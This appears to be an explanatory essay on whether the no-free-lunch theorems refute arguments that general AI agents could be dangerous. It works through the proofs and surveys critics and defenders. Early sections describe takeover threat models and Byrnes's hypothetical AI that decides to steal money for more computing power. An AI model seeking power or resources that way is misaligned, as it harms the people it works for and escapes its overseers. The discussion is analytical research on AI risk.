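# Do formal limits on learning undercut arguments about dangerous general AI agents?

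## What is the argument, and what does "general" mean in it?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loose term for AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work that people do. Some researchers expect that such systems, or more capable successors, could escape human control and cause a catastrophe as large as human extinction. Some critics of this prediction use the no-free-lunch theorems, a group of mathematical results from the 1990s about learning and search, to argue that a truly general AI cannot exist. Roughly, the theorems show that all methods perform equally well on average across all possible problems, because any advantage a method has on some problems is offset by worse performance on others.

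In premise form the argument runs:

1. The main threat models for AI assume highly general, goal-directed agents.
2. Formal results show that no learner is general.
3. So those threat models fail.

### Learners, agents and threat models

A learner is a procedure that uses data to make predictions or decisions about cases it has not seen. A spam filter, for example, learns from its training data, thousands of emails that people have marked as spam or genuine, and then has to sort new emails. Memorizing the old emails and their labels would not help it sort a new one. The learner needs some way to go beyond its examples, and the examples alone do not determine which way to use.

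A number puzzle shows why. Suppose a sequence begins 1, 2, 4. Someone who expects doubling will continue with 8, while someone who expects the gaps to grow by one each time (add 1, add 2, add 3) will continue with 7. Both rules fit the three numbers, and so do infinitely many others, such as 2ⁿ⁻¹ + c(n−1)(n−2)(n−3), where n is the position in the sequence. The second term is zero at positions 1, 2 and 3, so the formula gives 1, 2, 4 whatever the value of c. At position 4 it gives 8 + 6c, which can be any number, depending on c.

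A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one way of extending the data over others that fit equally well. In software, the bias can come from the designers' choice of model, the training procedure or earlier training. Whether a bias helps depends on where the problems come from. After 1, 2, 4, a bias toward doubling predicts 8, which is right if the sequence counts bacteria that divide every hour. It is wrong if the sequence counts the most pieces a pancake can be cut into with zero, one, two and then three straight cuts, because three cuts make at most 7.

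A system's task distribution is the set of problems it meets, weighted by how often each arises. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that any claim that a system learns generally "presupposes a structured task distribution", whether or not anyone states that distribution.

An agent is a system, such as a program that drives a car, that chooses actions over time in response to what it observes. A goal-directed agent chooses actions for their expected effect on some outcome, and adjusts when obstacles appear. Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, gives an example in *Response to Blake Richards*, a reply to a scientist who doubts that AGI is a coherent idea. Byrnes imagines an AI whose goal is to invent a better solar cell. It works out that more computing power would speed up its simulations, that computing power costs money, and that it could steal the money. A system is misaligned if it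 pursues aims its developers or users did not intend.

A threat model is a step-by-step account of how AI could cause a catastrophe, including the capabilities each step needs. The philosophers Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, review an influential one, in which advanced systems seek power as a means to their goals, obtain it, and cause a catastrophe. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that campaigns against building superhuman AI, holds a starker view. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) starts from the leading companies' aim of building AI "general enough to do anything a human can do". MIRI expects such systems to lead quickly to AI that surpasses people in every capacity and pursues goals, very likely the wrong ones. The argument is directed at accounts like these.

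### Who argues this way

Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist and writer, made a version of the case in a July 2017 essay that he later republished in his newsletter, The Intrinsic Perspective. The essay is about superintelligence, meaning a mind so capable that people would seem like children or even ants beside it. Hoel thinks that people who fear superintelligence picture intelligence as a single scale from rocks to a godlike machine. He prefers an evolutionary picture, in which intelligence is adaptation to a small niche among all possible problems. He writes that this framework "doesn't really allow for a superintelligence" and cites the no-free-lunch theorems in support. He concludes that "while a superintelligence is definable, it's not possible."

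Hoel notes that the theorems cover the whole space of possibilities without weighting problems by how likely they are. He rests his case instead on a broader "No Free Lunch principle", that adapting an organism or a neural network to one task handicaps it at others. He argues mainly by analogy. Nobody could construct an organism that resists heat better than deep-vent bacteria, outlasts a tardigrade and hunts better than a pack of orcas, and Hoel thinks a mind that beats every specialist is no more feasible. He also cites work by Julian Togelius and others in which no single game-playing program did well across a full selection of computer games. This is evidence that trade-offs exist, but Hoel says little about how much they would limit a machine with far more resources than a brain.

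*There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a blog post answering Hoel and the writer Kevin Kelly, addresses that gap. It grants that no mind can excel at everything, but argues that the skill that matters for safety is predicting and influencing the actual world. An AI could beat people at that while being hopeless at countless other problems. Human brains also have to run on little energy, fit through a birth canal and manage life in a group. A machine need not do these things, so its designer can trade away plenty of biological competence for more useful abilities. The post adds that mental abilities rise and fall together in most people, which one would not expect if each came at the expense of the rest. It also argues that human civilisation comes fairly close to being the impossible organism, since it can clear a square kilometre of tardigrades, which cannot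 do the same to us.

One reader of the post accepted nearly all of this but still thought the degree of specialisation mattered. The reader argued that if minds are unavoidably bundles of many specialised parts, progress will be gradual and spread over many systems, and a single AI is less likely to pull suddenly ahead of the rest. On that view, a limit on generality could change which threat models are plausible without eliminating the danger.

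Hoel's position has changed. In an endnote to the essay, he stands by his principle and still calls true superintelligence impossible, but expects human-equivalent "general" AI in his lifetime. In EconTalk's *Erik Hoel on the Threat to Humanity from AI*, he argues for treating AI as an existential threat, and in September 2026 he published an essay subtitled "It's time to ban smart machines making smarter machines". The 2017 argument has to be judged separately from his later views.

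Blake Richards, a neuroscientist and AI researcher at McGill University, put the argument more carefully in a 2022 interview with the podcaster Michaël Trazzi. He said that if AGI means "literally good at anything", then "it's just an impossibility, it cannot exist". In a passage that Byrnes quotes, he immediately added that the proof "refers to all possible tasks", which are very different from the tasks anyone cares about. He claimed no proof about the tasks people want done, but judged, partly from how AI systems of the time carried skills from one task to another, that there would be separate systems for science, robotics and conversation rather than one system for everything. He accepted that human-level generality is possible, since humans have it, and did not rule out somewhat more. Richards is also unworried about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent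 disaster. Krohn (2023), in *Universal Principles of Intelligence (Across Humans and Machines), with Prof. Blake Richards*, advertised a later interview as covering both why the AGI concept "isn't real" and why AI poses no such risk.

The AI researcher François Chollet appealed to the mathematics more directly in a 2017 essay against the idea of an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI keeps improving itself. He wrote that "there is no such thing as 'general' intelligence" and that "we know this for a fact" from the no-free-lunch theorem. MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) disputes that this follows from the theorem. It also quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who called the theorem trivial and thought that citing it as a source of useful limits on AI was "not a promising sign".

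Such claims are still being made. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) defends the thesis that AGI is impossible, against objections from theory and test results. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, use the no-free-lunch theorem to reject any definition of AGI that covers everything computable. They are criticizing the definition, not the warnings. They add that AI can be "groundbreaking and powerful" without being general, which a worried reader could take as a reason for more concern.

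### Three meanings of "general"

Goldfeder and colleagues sort definitions of AGI by whether the system can already do the tasks or can learn to do them, and by which tasks count. The tasks may be anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or only the important things humans can do. Three meanings matter most for the argument about catastrophe.

*Universal generality* is good performance on every possible problem, or on every computable one (every problem that some computer program can solve). In The Intrinsic Perspective, Hoel describes a measure of this kind by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, which adds up a system's performance on all possible problems and gives simpler problems more weight. He points out that Einstein would score rather low on it. A universally general system would have to play Go superbly, find the two matching pixels on a screen of television static,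 and solve problems that nobody has ever had a reason to pose.

*Human-range generality* is competence across roughly the range of tasks that people can do or learn to do. MIRI gives the example of astronauts, who could think well on the Moon even though natural selection never prepared the human brain for it. They could do so because the Moon has enough in common with the Earth for past experience to remain a guide. In a universe where the future bore no describable relation to the past, the same brain would fail. A well-known definition of superintelligence by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) quotes, has a similar limit on scope, since it requires performance well beyond that of humans in "virtually all domains of interest".

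*Adaptability* is the ability to acquire new skills quickly, whatever skills the system has now. Byrnes gives the example of an AI that is asked to predict how a protein folds but doesn't know how. An adaptable system would download AlphaFold, an existing program that does this. If AlphaFold did not exist, the system would read the textbooks and try to invent it.

Much of the disagreement between Byrnes and Richards comes from this last distinction. Richards lists protein folding, traffic management and friendly conversation as things no one system will do together, and as finished skills they do have little in common. Byrnes replies that figuring out what kind of system would solve a problem, and then building it, is much the same from one field to the next. A single agent good at that work could end up covering Richards's whole list by making tools or training other AIs. Goldfeder and colleagues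 also value adaptability, but they deny that human adaptability should be called "general", because people adapt well only within the range that evolution equipped them for. Yann LeCun, one of their co-authors, has clashed publicly with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, over that claim.

### Where the argument could break

The argument depends on an unstated premise, that the agents in the threat models get their competence by learning, so a limit on learners is also a limit on them. That is easy to grant for current AI. The argument also requires "general" to mean the same thing for the agents as it does for the learners. A reader of Hoel's essay drew a parallel with the speed of light, which limits how fast anything can move but doesn't prevent a machine from moving faster than a person.

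If "general" means universally general in both premises, the claim about learners is close to what the theorems are about, but the claim about threat models becomes the very strong claim that a catastrophe would require a system that is good at every possible problem. MIRI's and Bostrom's wordings both require less. If "general" means having a human range of abilities, the claim about threat models matches what their proponents write, but the claim about learners needs a result that prevents any machine from handling the range of problems that people handle. If it means adaptable, the result would have to limit how quickly a machine can pick up new skills. On each of these readings the conclusion follows if both premises are true, but if the meaning changes between the premises, both can be true and the conclusion false.

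AISafety.info, an educational site about AI risk, says the argument makes exactly this change of meaning. The argument's defenders can still try to show that a weaker form of the same limit holds within the human range. Hoel's principle is one attempt. Goldfeder and colleagues make another when they argue that a system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. The human range is finite, so they also need to show that a system which concentrates on a narrow task will usually outdo one that must also cover unrelated tasks. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* calls the existing theorems "uninteresting", because a mind that succeeds in most environments, rather than all, would be enough. It then asks whether generalising intelligence might be very hard anyway.

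Anyone who thinks the warnings survive can resist at three points:

- The theorems do not apply. They average over all possible problems, and the problems that the world poses have a structure that a learner can exploit.
- The agents need less than universal generality. Even if the theorems do apply, a system could be worse than chance on endless irrelevant problems and still outmatch people in science, persuasion and strategy.
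- The dangers need no general agent. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, locates the fundamental danger in the power that superintelligent AI would confer and in lower barriers to making dangerous technologies, whether or not any system goes "rogue". The same thought may extend to a domain-confined system, one that is competent only within a bounded field such as protein design.

These replies are independent and require different evidence. The first depends on what the theorems prove and what they assume about the problems a learner will face.

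## What do the no-free-lunch theorems prove?

The no-free-lunch theorems are several results about different tasks, with different assumptions. Most of their proofs rest on the same counting argument, which a very small example can illustrate.

### Three days of oatmeal

*The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) describes someone who eats oatmeal every morning and tries to predict, before breakfast, whether it will be tasty (T) or not (N). The only evidence is how it tasted on earlier days. Over three days there are 2³ = 8 possible histories, from TTT to NNN. A predictor is a rule that gives a guess for every record the person might have. There is one possible record on the first day (the empty one), two on the second and four on the third. With two possible guesses for each of these seven records, there are 2⁷ = 128 possible predictors.

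Two predictors can draw opposite lessons from the past. Both guess T on the first day. From then on, the repeater guesses that each day will be like the day before, and the contrarian guesses that it will be the opposite.

| History | Repeater's guesses | Repeater's errors | Contrarian's guesses | Contrarian's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTT | TTT | 0 | TNN | 2 |
| TTN | TTT | 1 | TNN | 1 |
| TNT | TTN | 2 | TNT | 0 |
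| TNN | TTN | 1 | TNT | 1 |
| NTT | TNT | 2 | TTN | 2 |
| NTN | TNT | 3 | TTN | 1 |
| NNT | TNN | 2 | TTT | 2 |
| NNN | TNN | 1 | TTT | 3 |

Each of the 128 predictors makes no errors in one of the eight histories, one error in three, two errors in three and three errors in one. The share of its three guesses that are wrong therefore averages 1/2 over the eight histories, the same as expected from flipping a coin.

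This is because, for any predictor, exactly one history produces a given pattern of hits and misses, such as hit, miss, hit. The empty record determines the first guess, and the pattern determines whether the first outcome matches it. The resulting record then determines the second guess, and so on. With three outcomes, each of the eight patterns therefore corresponds to a different one of the eight histories, whatever the predictor. One pattern has no misses, three have one miss, three have two and one has three.

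The totals are equal, but the results on particular histories differ. The repeater makes two fewer errors than the contrarian in TTT and NNN, the contrarian makes two fewer in TNT and NTN, and they tie in the other four. Someone who knew that the oatmeal never changes from day to day would have good reason to choose the repeater.

### Learning from labeled examples

In supervised learning, the learner receives correctly labeled cases and then labels new ones, as a spam filter does. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, and Schaffer (1994), in *A Conservation Law for Generalization Performance*, proved the best-known no-free-lunch theorems for this task. Schaffer compared his result to a conservation law in physics because good performance in some learning situations must be offset by equally bad performance in others.

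In its simplest form, the theorem assumes a finite number of possible cases, each with a correct label of 0 or 1. The learner sees the labels of some cases but not all. The theorem is that every learner's error on the unseen cases, averaged over all possible labelings with equal weight, is exactly 1/2.

The proof starts with one unseen case, x. All the labelings can be sorted into pairs that agree everywhere except at x. Because x is unseen, the two labelings in a pair produce the same training data. The learner therefore gives the same answer for x under both, and that answer is right for exactly one of them. So across all labelings, the learner is wrong about x exactly half the time. The same argument applies to every other unseen case, so the learner's average error on unseen cases, across all labelings, is also one half.

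Sterkenburg and Grünwald illustrate this with eight kinds of bowls of oatmeal, which are hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not. If a learner has tasted six kinds, there are four ways to label the remaining two. Whatever the learner predicts, it gets both right under one labeling, one right under two, and neither right under the last. Wolpert's and Schaffer's original results also cover noisy labels, where two identical bowls can taste different.

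The proof needs three assumptions:

- **Equal weights.** If one labeling in a pair is more likely than the other, a learner can do better than 1/2 by favoring it. The main criticism of the theorem concerns this assumption, which *For Every Generalization Action, Is There Really an Equal and Opposite Reaction?* calls relevant only in "a uniformly random universe".
- **Only unseen cases count.** A learner that memorizes its examples will get those cases right if they come up again. Wolpert regards performance on unseen cases as the natural measure of generalization, but most of learning theory counts all cases.
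- **All errors are equally bad.** In a 1995 working paper, Wolpert showed that the equality fails for other penalties, such as the squared distance between the guess and the truth. With labels of 0 and 1, a guess of 1/2 then always costs 1/4, while a firm guess costs 0 or 1 and averages 1/2. Averaged over all labelings, hedging is therefore better than guessing firmly.

Wolpert's favorite illustration is cross-validation, a standard way of choosing between learning methods. A researcher sets aside part of the data, trains each method on the rest, and picks the one that does best on the part set aside. Anti-cross-validation picks the one that does worst. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems? (2020)*, Wolpert explains that, according to the theorem, anti-cross-validation beats cross-validation under as many labelings as it loses, when labelings are weighted by the size of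 the advantage. He concedes that it is difficult to produce an actual labeling under which anti-cross-validation wins.

### Searching for a good solution

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved a similar theorem about search, the task of finding a good candidate among many, such as a short delivery route. A search method tries a candidate, learns its score, and uses the scores so far to choose what to try next. A problem is a complete table of scores, one for each candidate. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, write the theorem this way, for any two methods a and b:

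Σ_f δ(k, c(Y(f, m, a))) = Σ_f δ(k, c(Y(f, m, b)))

Here f is a problem, and Σ_f means adding up over all possible problems. Y(f, m, a) is the list of scores that method a has found on problem f after trying m different candidates. The function c turns that list into a single measure of performance, such as the best score so far. δ is 1 if that measure equals k and 0 otherwise. Each side therefore counts the problems on which a method achieves performance k, and the two counts are equal for every k, m and c.

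Suppose there are four candidates and every score is 0 or 1, which makes 16 possible problems. After trying two candidates, any method has seen one of four lists of scores: 00, 01, 10 or 11. Each list arises from exactly four problems, because the two observed scores are fixed and the other two can be anything. In general, with |X| candidates and |Y| possible scores, each list of m scores arises from |Y|^(|X|−m) problems, whatever the search method. Across all problems, each list therefore occurs equally often for every method, and so does any value calculated from the lists.

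Hill climbing is a method that keeps moving to a neighboring candidate with a higher score. Wolpert and Macready point out the surprising consequence that, averaged over all problems, hill climbing is no better at finding a high score than a method that keeps moving downhill, and neither beats trying candidates at random.

The theorem assumes finitely many candidates and scores, which is always true on a digital computer. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum (2014)* finds that, for functions on the real numbers, such theorems hold only in a few extreme cases. The theorem counts only the distinct candidates a method tries, ignoring repeat trials and running time. It covers only methods that learn about a problem by trying complete candidates. This excludes branch and bound, a technique that rules out whole groups of candidates by examining partial solutions. Wolpert and Macready later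 found exceptions in some forms of co-evolution, where candidates compete with one another.

### A version that needs no average

A critic can reject the theorems above by rejecting their equal weights. The version in *Understanding Machine Learning* (2014), a standard textbook by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David, is harder to escape, because it assumes no weighting of problems at all. Hirata (2026), in *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning*, gives a computer-checked proof with exact constants. Take any learner and any number m of training examples that is less than half the number of possible cases. Then there is a task with these two properties:

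- Some predictor gets every case right.
- With probability at least 1/7 over the random draw of the m examples, the learner ends up with an error rate above 1/8.

The error rate here includes cases the learner has already seen. Different proofs give different constants. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization (2019)*, for example, proves that the error is at least 1/10 with probability at least 1/10.

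The proof reuses the pairing argument. The training examples are drawn at random from a set of 2m possible cases. The learner sees at most m of them, so at least half remain unseen. Averaged over all labelings, it is wrong on half of the unseen cases, so its average error over all 2m cases is at least 1/4. At least one labeling, the hard task, must therefore give an expected error of at least 1/4.

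The constants 1/8 and 1/7 come from the last step of the proof. Let p be the probability that the error on the hard task exceeds 1/8. Since the error can never exceed 1, the expected error is at most p + (1 − p)/8. For the expected error to reach 1/4, p must be at least 1/7.

The proof averages over labelings only to show that a hard task exists, much as an average height of 170 cm shows that somebody is at least 170 cm tall. The conclusion holds however unlikely that task is.

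Large amounts of data do not remove the limit. Thirty yes-or-no features can describe about a billion cases, so the theorem would still apply to a learner with half a billion examples. But the failure it guarantees is modest. An error rate just above 1/8, in one out of seven random draws of the training data, would satisfy it. The theorem also guarantees that a perfect predictor exists for the task, but this could be a rule that ignores all training data and always gives the correct labels for that one task, even if it were useless for everything else.

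Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, calls results of this kind "absolute" because they do not depend on how anyone weights the problems. The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave an early one in 1963, when he showed how to construct, for any learning machine, a regular sequence that the machine cannot learn to continue. One simple way is to make each new item the opposite of what the machine predicts. A second machine could predict both that sequence and everything the first machine could predict. Putnam concluded that "there cannot exist a cleverest learning machine".

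Belot also compares how many sequences a method can and cannot learn. A method learns an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s if, from some point on, it predicts every item correctly. After its last error, the sequence simply follows the method's predictions, so the items up to that error determine the whole sequence. One could number all the possible finite beginnings 1, 2, 3 and so on, but there are too many infinite sequences to number this way. Any method therefore fails on a larger infinity of sequences than it learns.

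Even so, learners in this setting need not be equally good. Belot proves for several kinds of learner that any method has a rival that succeeds wherever the first does and in other situations too. Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that this conflicts with the idea that all learners are equivalent, since there are better and better learners but no best one. The absence of a perfectly general learner doesn't rule out a machine that learns everything people can learn and more.

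### When are all search methods equal?

The search theorem averages over every possible problem, while a real user faces some smaller set. Schumacher, Vose and Whitley showed in 2001 that, when every problem in the set is equally likely, the equality still holds if and only if the set is closed under permutation. This means that whenever the set contains a problem, it also contains every problem made by rearranging that problem's scores among the candidates.

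If one of four boxes contains a prize, there are four possible problems, one for each location. This set of problems is closed under permutation, because moving the prize to another box gives another problem in the set. Any method that never reopens a box finds the prize after 2.5 tries on average. This agrees with a general formula that Igel and Toussaint quote, (|X| + 1)/(n + 1), where |X| is the number of candidates and n is the number of winning ones.

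Now suppose the prize is never in box 4. Only three problems remain, and the set is no longer closed, because moving the prize to box 4 gives a problem outside it. This one restriction is enough to make some methods better than others. Opening the boxes in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 now takes 2 tries on average, while the order 4, 1, 2, 3 takes 3.

Sroka (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization*, tested all 24 fixed orders of trying four candidates on all 16 tables that assign each candidate a 0 or 1. Over the full set, the results were consistent with the theorem. Sroka then made two new sets of problems by adding and subtracting the original tables. On these, some orders ranked consistently above others.

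Closed sets are rare. With four candidates and scores of 0 or 1, a closed set must contain either all or none of the tables with a given number of 1s. There are five such groups, for zero to four 1s, so only 2⁵ − 1 = 31 of the 2¹⁶ − 1 = 65,535 non-empty sets of tables are closed. Igel and Toussaint (2003), in *On classes of functions for which No Free Lunch results hold*, calculate that with eight candidates the proportion is about 10⁻⁷⁴.

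They also extended the condition to problems that are not equally likely. All methods then perform equally well on average exactly when any two problems that are rearrangements of each other have the same probability. Problems with different collections of scores can differ in probability by any amount, so unequal probabilities alone do not break the equality.

The rarity of closed sets is weaker evidence than the figure of 10⁻⁷⁴ makes it seem, because the calculation treats every set of problems as equally likely to be the one that matters. Igel and Toussaint recognize this difficulty and argue that the closed sets are probably not the important ones, because practical problems tend to have some notion of neighboring candidates. For example, suppose adding one gram of sugar never turns the best possible cake into the worst. A set of problems with this property cannot be closed, since some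 rearrangement of the scores would make the best and worst cakes differ by only a gram of sugar.

Breaking the equality guarantees only that some methods differ on some measure of performance. The difference could be tiny, or could concern a measure that nobody cares about. Igel and Toussaint call this a "free appetizer" rather than a free lunch. Someone who wants to show that a powerful general method is possible needs to know how much structure the problems have and whether a method can exploit it.

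### What follows, and what does not

Sterkenburg and Grünwald state that, even without the equal weights, the supervised-learning theorems show that for any learner that works from data alone, there is a situation in which it does badly and another such learner does well. So every such learner needs an inductive bias, and that bias will be wrong for some learnable task. In an earlier paper, *On the Connection between In-sample Testing and Generalization Error*, Wolpert similarly concluded that anyone who fits a rule to data and relies on it for new cases is making "an assumption about the physical universe".

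The theorems cover methods that learn from data alone, but Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that many standard methods also take a model as an input, such as the assumption that the data lie close to a straight line. The user can change the model from one task to the next, so the method itself is not committed to a single bias. The theorems still apply if the user and the method are treated as one larger learner, as Wolpert does when he treats a scientist who chooses among favorite methods as a learning algorithm. On that view, the theorems limit human scientists as much as machines.

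The theorems prove that hard tasks exist, or that failures balance successes over all possible tasks. They do not establish how often the hard tasks arise, so they do not show that a learner will fail on any problem people actually face. In a 1996 passage that Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote, Wolpert made clear that he was not claiming that all algorithms are equivalent "in practice, in the real world".

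The theorems also don't show that getting better at one ordinary task means getting worse at another, which is the kind of trade-off Hoel's principle describes. The pairing argument shows where the offsetting failures are. Take a spam filter that mislabels 1% of new emails. One possible labeling agrees with all the training data but reverses the correct label of every new email. Under that labeling, the same filter would be wrong 99% of the time, so the two error rates average 50%. The filter's success on real mail is fully offset by its failure in an imaginary world where spam and genuine mail switch places as soon as training ends. The theorems give no reason to think that the filter must also be bad at translation or chess, or that a system that learned those skills would have to get worse at sorting mail.

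## Do the theorems apply to the problems the real world poses?

Wolpert's average gives equal weight to a world in which spam and genuine mail switch places after training and a world in which they don't. Critics of the theorems usually accept the proofs but object to this weighting, because it seems to describe a universe very unlike ours.

### What equal weighting assumes

Suppose someone has seen a million 1s in a row and has to guess whether the next digit will be 0 or 1. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, use this case to show that it assumes a lot to treat all sequences as equally likely. Under that assumption, the chances are even, whether the run is a million digits long or a billion, because the run followed by a 1 is exactly as likely as the run followed by a 0.

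Rao, Gordon and Spears made the general point in *For Every Generalization Action, Is There Really an Equal and Opposite Reaction?* (1995). Under equal weighting, the cases a learner has seen carry no information about the cases it hasn't, so all learners tie. They and Wolpert found that learners also tie under some unequal weightings. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that this doesn't remove the objection, since those weightings must keep a certain symmetry and may make learning just as hard.

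The philosopher Gerhard Schurz, whom Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite, argues that equal weights assume a great deal about the world, though they can look neutral. When extended to infinite sequences of 0s and 1s, equal weights give the sequences that no program can generate a probability of 1 together. Someone who adopts equal weights is therefore certain, before seeing any data, that the world is irregular.

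### Who has to defend a weighting?

In 2020 Wolpert wrote that the theorems should "in no sense" be read as advocating equal weights, which he treats as a tool for proving results about unequal ones. But he thinks his critics should defend whatever weighting they prefer. In 1996 he argued that changing the weights could favor any method over any other. Across all possible weightings, as many favor method A over method B as the reverse, so he called equal weighting the average case. He concluded that "the burden is on the user of a particular learning algorithm" to show that the true weighting suits it.

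Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that averaging over weightings raises the same problem, because it requires a weighting of the weightings. Wolpert again chooses equal weights without saying why. His claim that all learners are equivalent depends on that choice, so he too has to justify it.

They also question what it means to give a learning problem a probability. The number could express someone's degree of belief, but philosophers and statisticians have long abandoned the idea that a person who is ignorant about the possibilities must believe in each equally. It could instead be a physical chance, which seems to be what Wolpert has in mind. Someone would then need to explain what physical process generates learning problems at random, and why it would generate each one equally often.

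Wolpert wrote in 1992 that nobody can rule out a patternless universe by pure reasoning, and this is hard to deny. But the argument against dangerous general agents also requires reason to believe that broad learners will fail in the universe we have.

The modest claim is close to David Hume's eighteenth-century argument about what justifies our expectation that the future will resemble the past. Logic can't justify it, because a pattern can break tomorrow without contradiction. Experience can't justify it without circularity, because past success supports the expectation only if the future resembles the past. Sterkenburg and Grünwald treat the theorems as a mathematical version of the point about logic. Some philosophers reply that nobody needs a general principle that nature is uniform, since each inference relies on its own local assumption, such as that this batch of steel resembles the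 last one. Sterkenburg and Grünwald see merit in this but note that each local assumption then needs support from another. However philosophers settle the matter, Hume's doubt applies equally to every inference from experience, including an engineer's confidence in a bridge, a critic's confidence that AI will keep failing where it has failed before, and a broad learner's predictions.

### How to measure structure

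The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A million 1s have low complexity because a very short program can print them. A record of a million coin flips almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, since no program can do much better than listing the flips. Changing the programming language changes the complexity by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a program that translates one language into the other. No single procedure can calculate the complexity of every piece of data, but the size of a compressed file plus the size of the program that unpacks it gives an upper limit.

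A counting argument shows how rare structure is among all possible strings of n bits. If a program produces a string and is at least k bits shorter than it, the program has at most n − k bits. The number of programs of that length or less is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ = 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁺¹ − 1

There are fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁺¹ programs of at most n − k bits, and each produces at most one string. Since there are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, the share with a description at least k bits shorter than themselves is less than 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁺¹/2ⁿ, which is 2¹⁻ᵏ. For k = 20, that is fewer than one string in 524,288, whether the strings have a hundred bits or a billion.

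Giving every labeling equal weight is the same as choosing each label by flipping a coin. The average in the no-free-lunch theorem is therefore almost entirely over problems with no significant pattern.

### Learners that favor simple explanations

Scientists usually prefer the simplest theory that fits their data, a principle known as Occam's razor. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, applied this principle by giving more weight to problems whose labelings short programs can produce. They call this bias universal because it favors structured problems over random ones without favoring any particular kind of structure.

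Under this weighting, learners no longer tie. Suppose a learner has seen only 1s and guesses 1 for the few remaining cases. As the total number of cases grows, the all-1s labeling keeps a fixed share of the total weight, while the share of labelings that differ from it only in the last few cases shrinks toward zero. The learner's guess is therefore probably right, and its average error over all labelings can fall below 1/2. Lattimore and Hutter call this result "extremely weak" because the advantage may be tiny.

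Their main theorem is more informative, and it does not average over problems at all. It concerns a learner that always chooses the simplest labeling consistent with its examples. For a large number of cases that are themselves simple to describe, and a small share of labeled examples, they give this approximate limit on the learner's error rate on unseen cases:

error ≲ 2K / (θn)

Here K is the complexity of the true labeling, n is the number of cases and θ is the share whose labels the learner sees. Suppose a 1,000-bit program can generate the correct labels for a million cases, and the learner sees a tenth of them. The limit on the error rate is about 2,000/100,000, or 2%. If the labels come from coin flips, K is about a million and the formula gives a limit of 20, which guarantees nothing because an error rate can't exceed 1.

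The guarantee depends on a good selection of examples. Lattimore and Hutter illustrate this with the 16 strings of four bits, from 0000 to 1111, where the correct label is the first bit. If a learner sees only the first eight strings, every label is 0, so the simplest rule that fits is "always 0", which is wrong for the other eight. If the strings are chosen by coin flips instead, the learner will probably find the right rule. Preferring simple rules therefore doesn't protect a learner from training data that leave out a whole region of the problem.

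No computer can run this learner exactly, because it would have to find the shortest program for arbitrary data. The theorem shows that one bias can suit every sufficiently simple problem. Whether practical systems have anything like that bias is an empirical question.

### Do real data and neural networks fit together?

Goldblum and colleagues looked for evidence of the match in both data and networks. They first posted their work in 2023, and it appeared at a conference in 2024. By then, the language models they tested, OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3, were several years old.

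They begin with a no-free-lunch theorem of their own, which replaces the usual average with complexity. Suppose n labels are chosen at random from C classes. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier satisfies

CE ≥ ln C − (ln 2 / n)(K + 2 log₂ K + log(1/δ) + c)

CE is the cross-entropy, a penalty that is large when the classifier gives the correct labels low probability. A classifier that gives every class the same probability scores ln C. K is the classifier's complexity and c is a small constant. On random labels, a classifier can beat guessing only by storing labels in its program, so its size limits how much better than guessing it can do. With a billion random yes-or-no labels, a million-bit classifier could lower the penalty from 0.693 by only about 0.0007.

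Conversely, if a classifier of modest size beats guessing on a large dataset, it can be used to compress the labels, which shows that they were not random. Goldblum and colleagues compressed labels this way with networks trained on tables of data from many fields and others trained on two standard collections of small photographs. They added up the bits needed to correct the network's predictions, store the compressed network and store the code that unpacks everything. They compared this total with the bits needed to list the labels directly, which is log₂ C per label for C classes, or about 3.3 for ten classes. The networks gave a much shorter description for most of the tables and for the photographs, which rules out equal weighting for these data with extremely high confidence.

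In another experiment, Goldblum and colleagues deliberately tested convolutional networks on data unsuited to them. These networks are designed for images, and their structure is based on the assumption that neighboring pixels are related and that an object looks the same wherever it appears. The researchers took tables on subjects such as ad clicks and airline delays, turned each row into a small picture with one pixel per column, and trained networks on the pictures. The position of a pixel had no meaning, yet the networks predicted well on new rows.

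To explain why, they used a known limit on how much worse a classifier does on new cases than on its training data. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is at most √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n), where K is the classifier's compressed size in bits and n is the number of training examples. For a network that compresses to 10,000 bits and a million training examples, this comes to about 6 percentage points at 99% confidence. Limits of this kind accounted for most of the networks' success in the experiment. The networks' simplicity was enough for this, even though their assumptions about images were useless for tables. The experiment doesn't show that image networks match the best methods for tables. The researchers also trained a new network for each table, so the result concerns one learning method that works in many fields, not one trained system that is competent in all of them.

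They then tested whether language models give higher probability to simple sequences. For GPT-3, they generated number sequences from short formulas that used addition, multiplication and integer division. For example, the formula (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15. The probability that GPT-3 gave a sequence fell exponentially with the length of the shortest formula that produces it, and the largest version of GPT-3 favored simple sequences more strongly than much smaller versions did.

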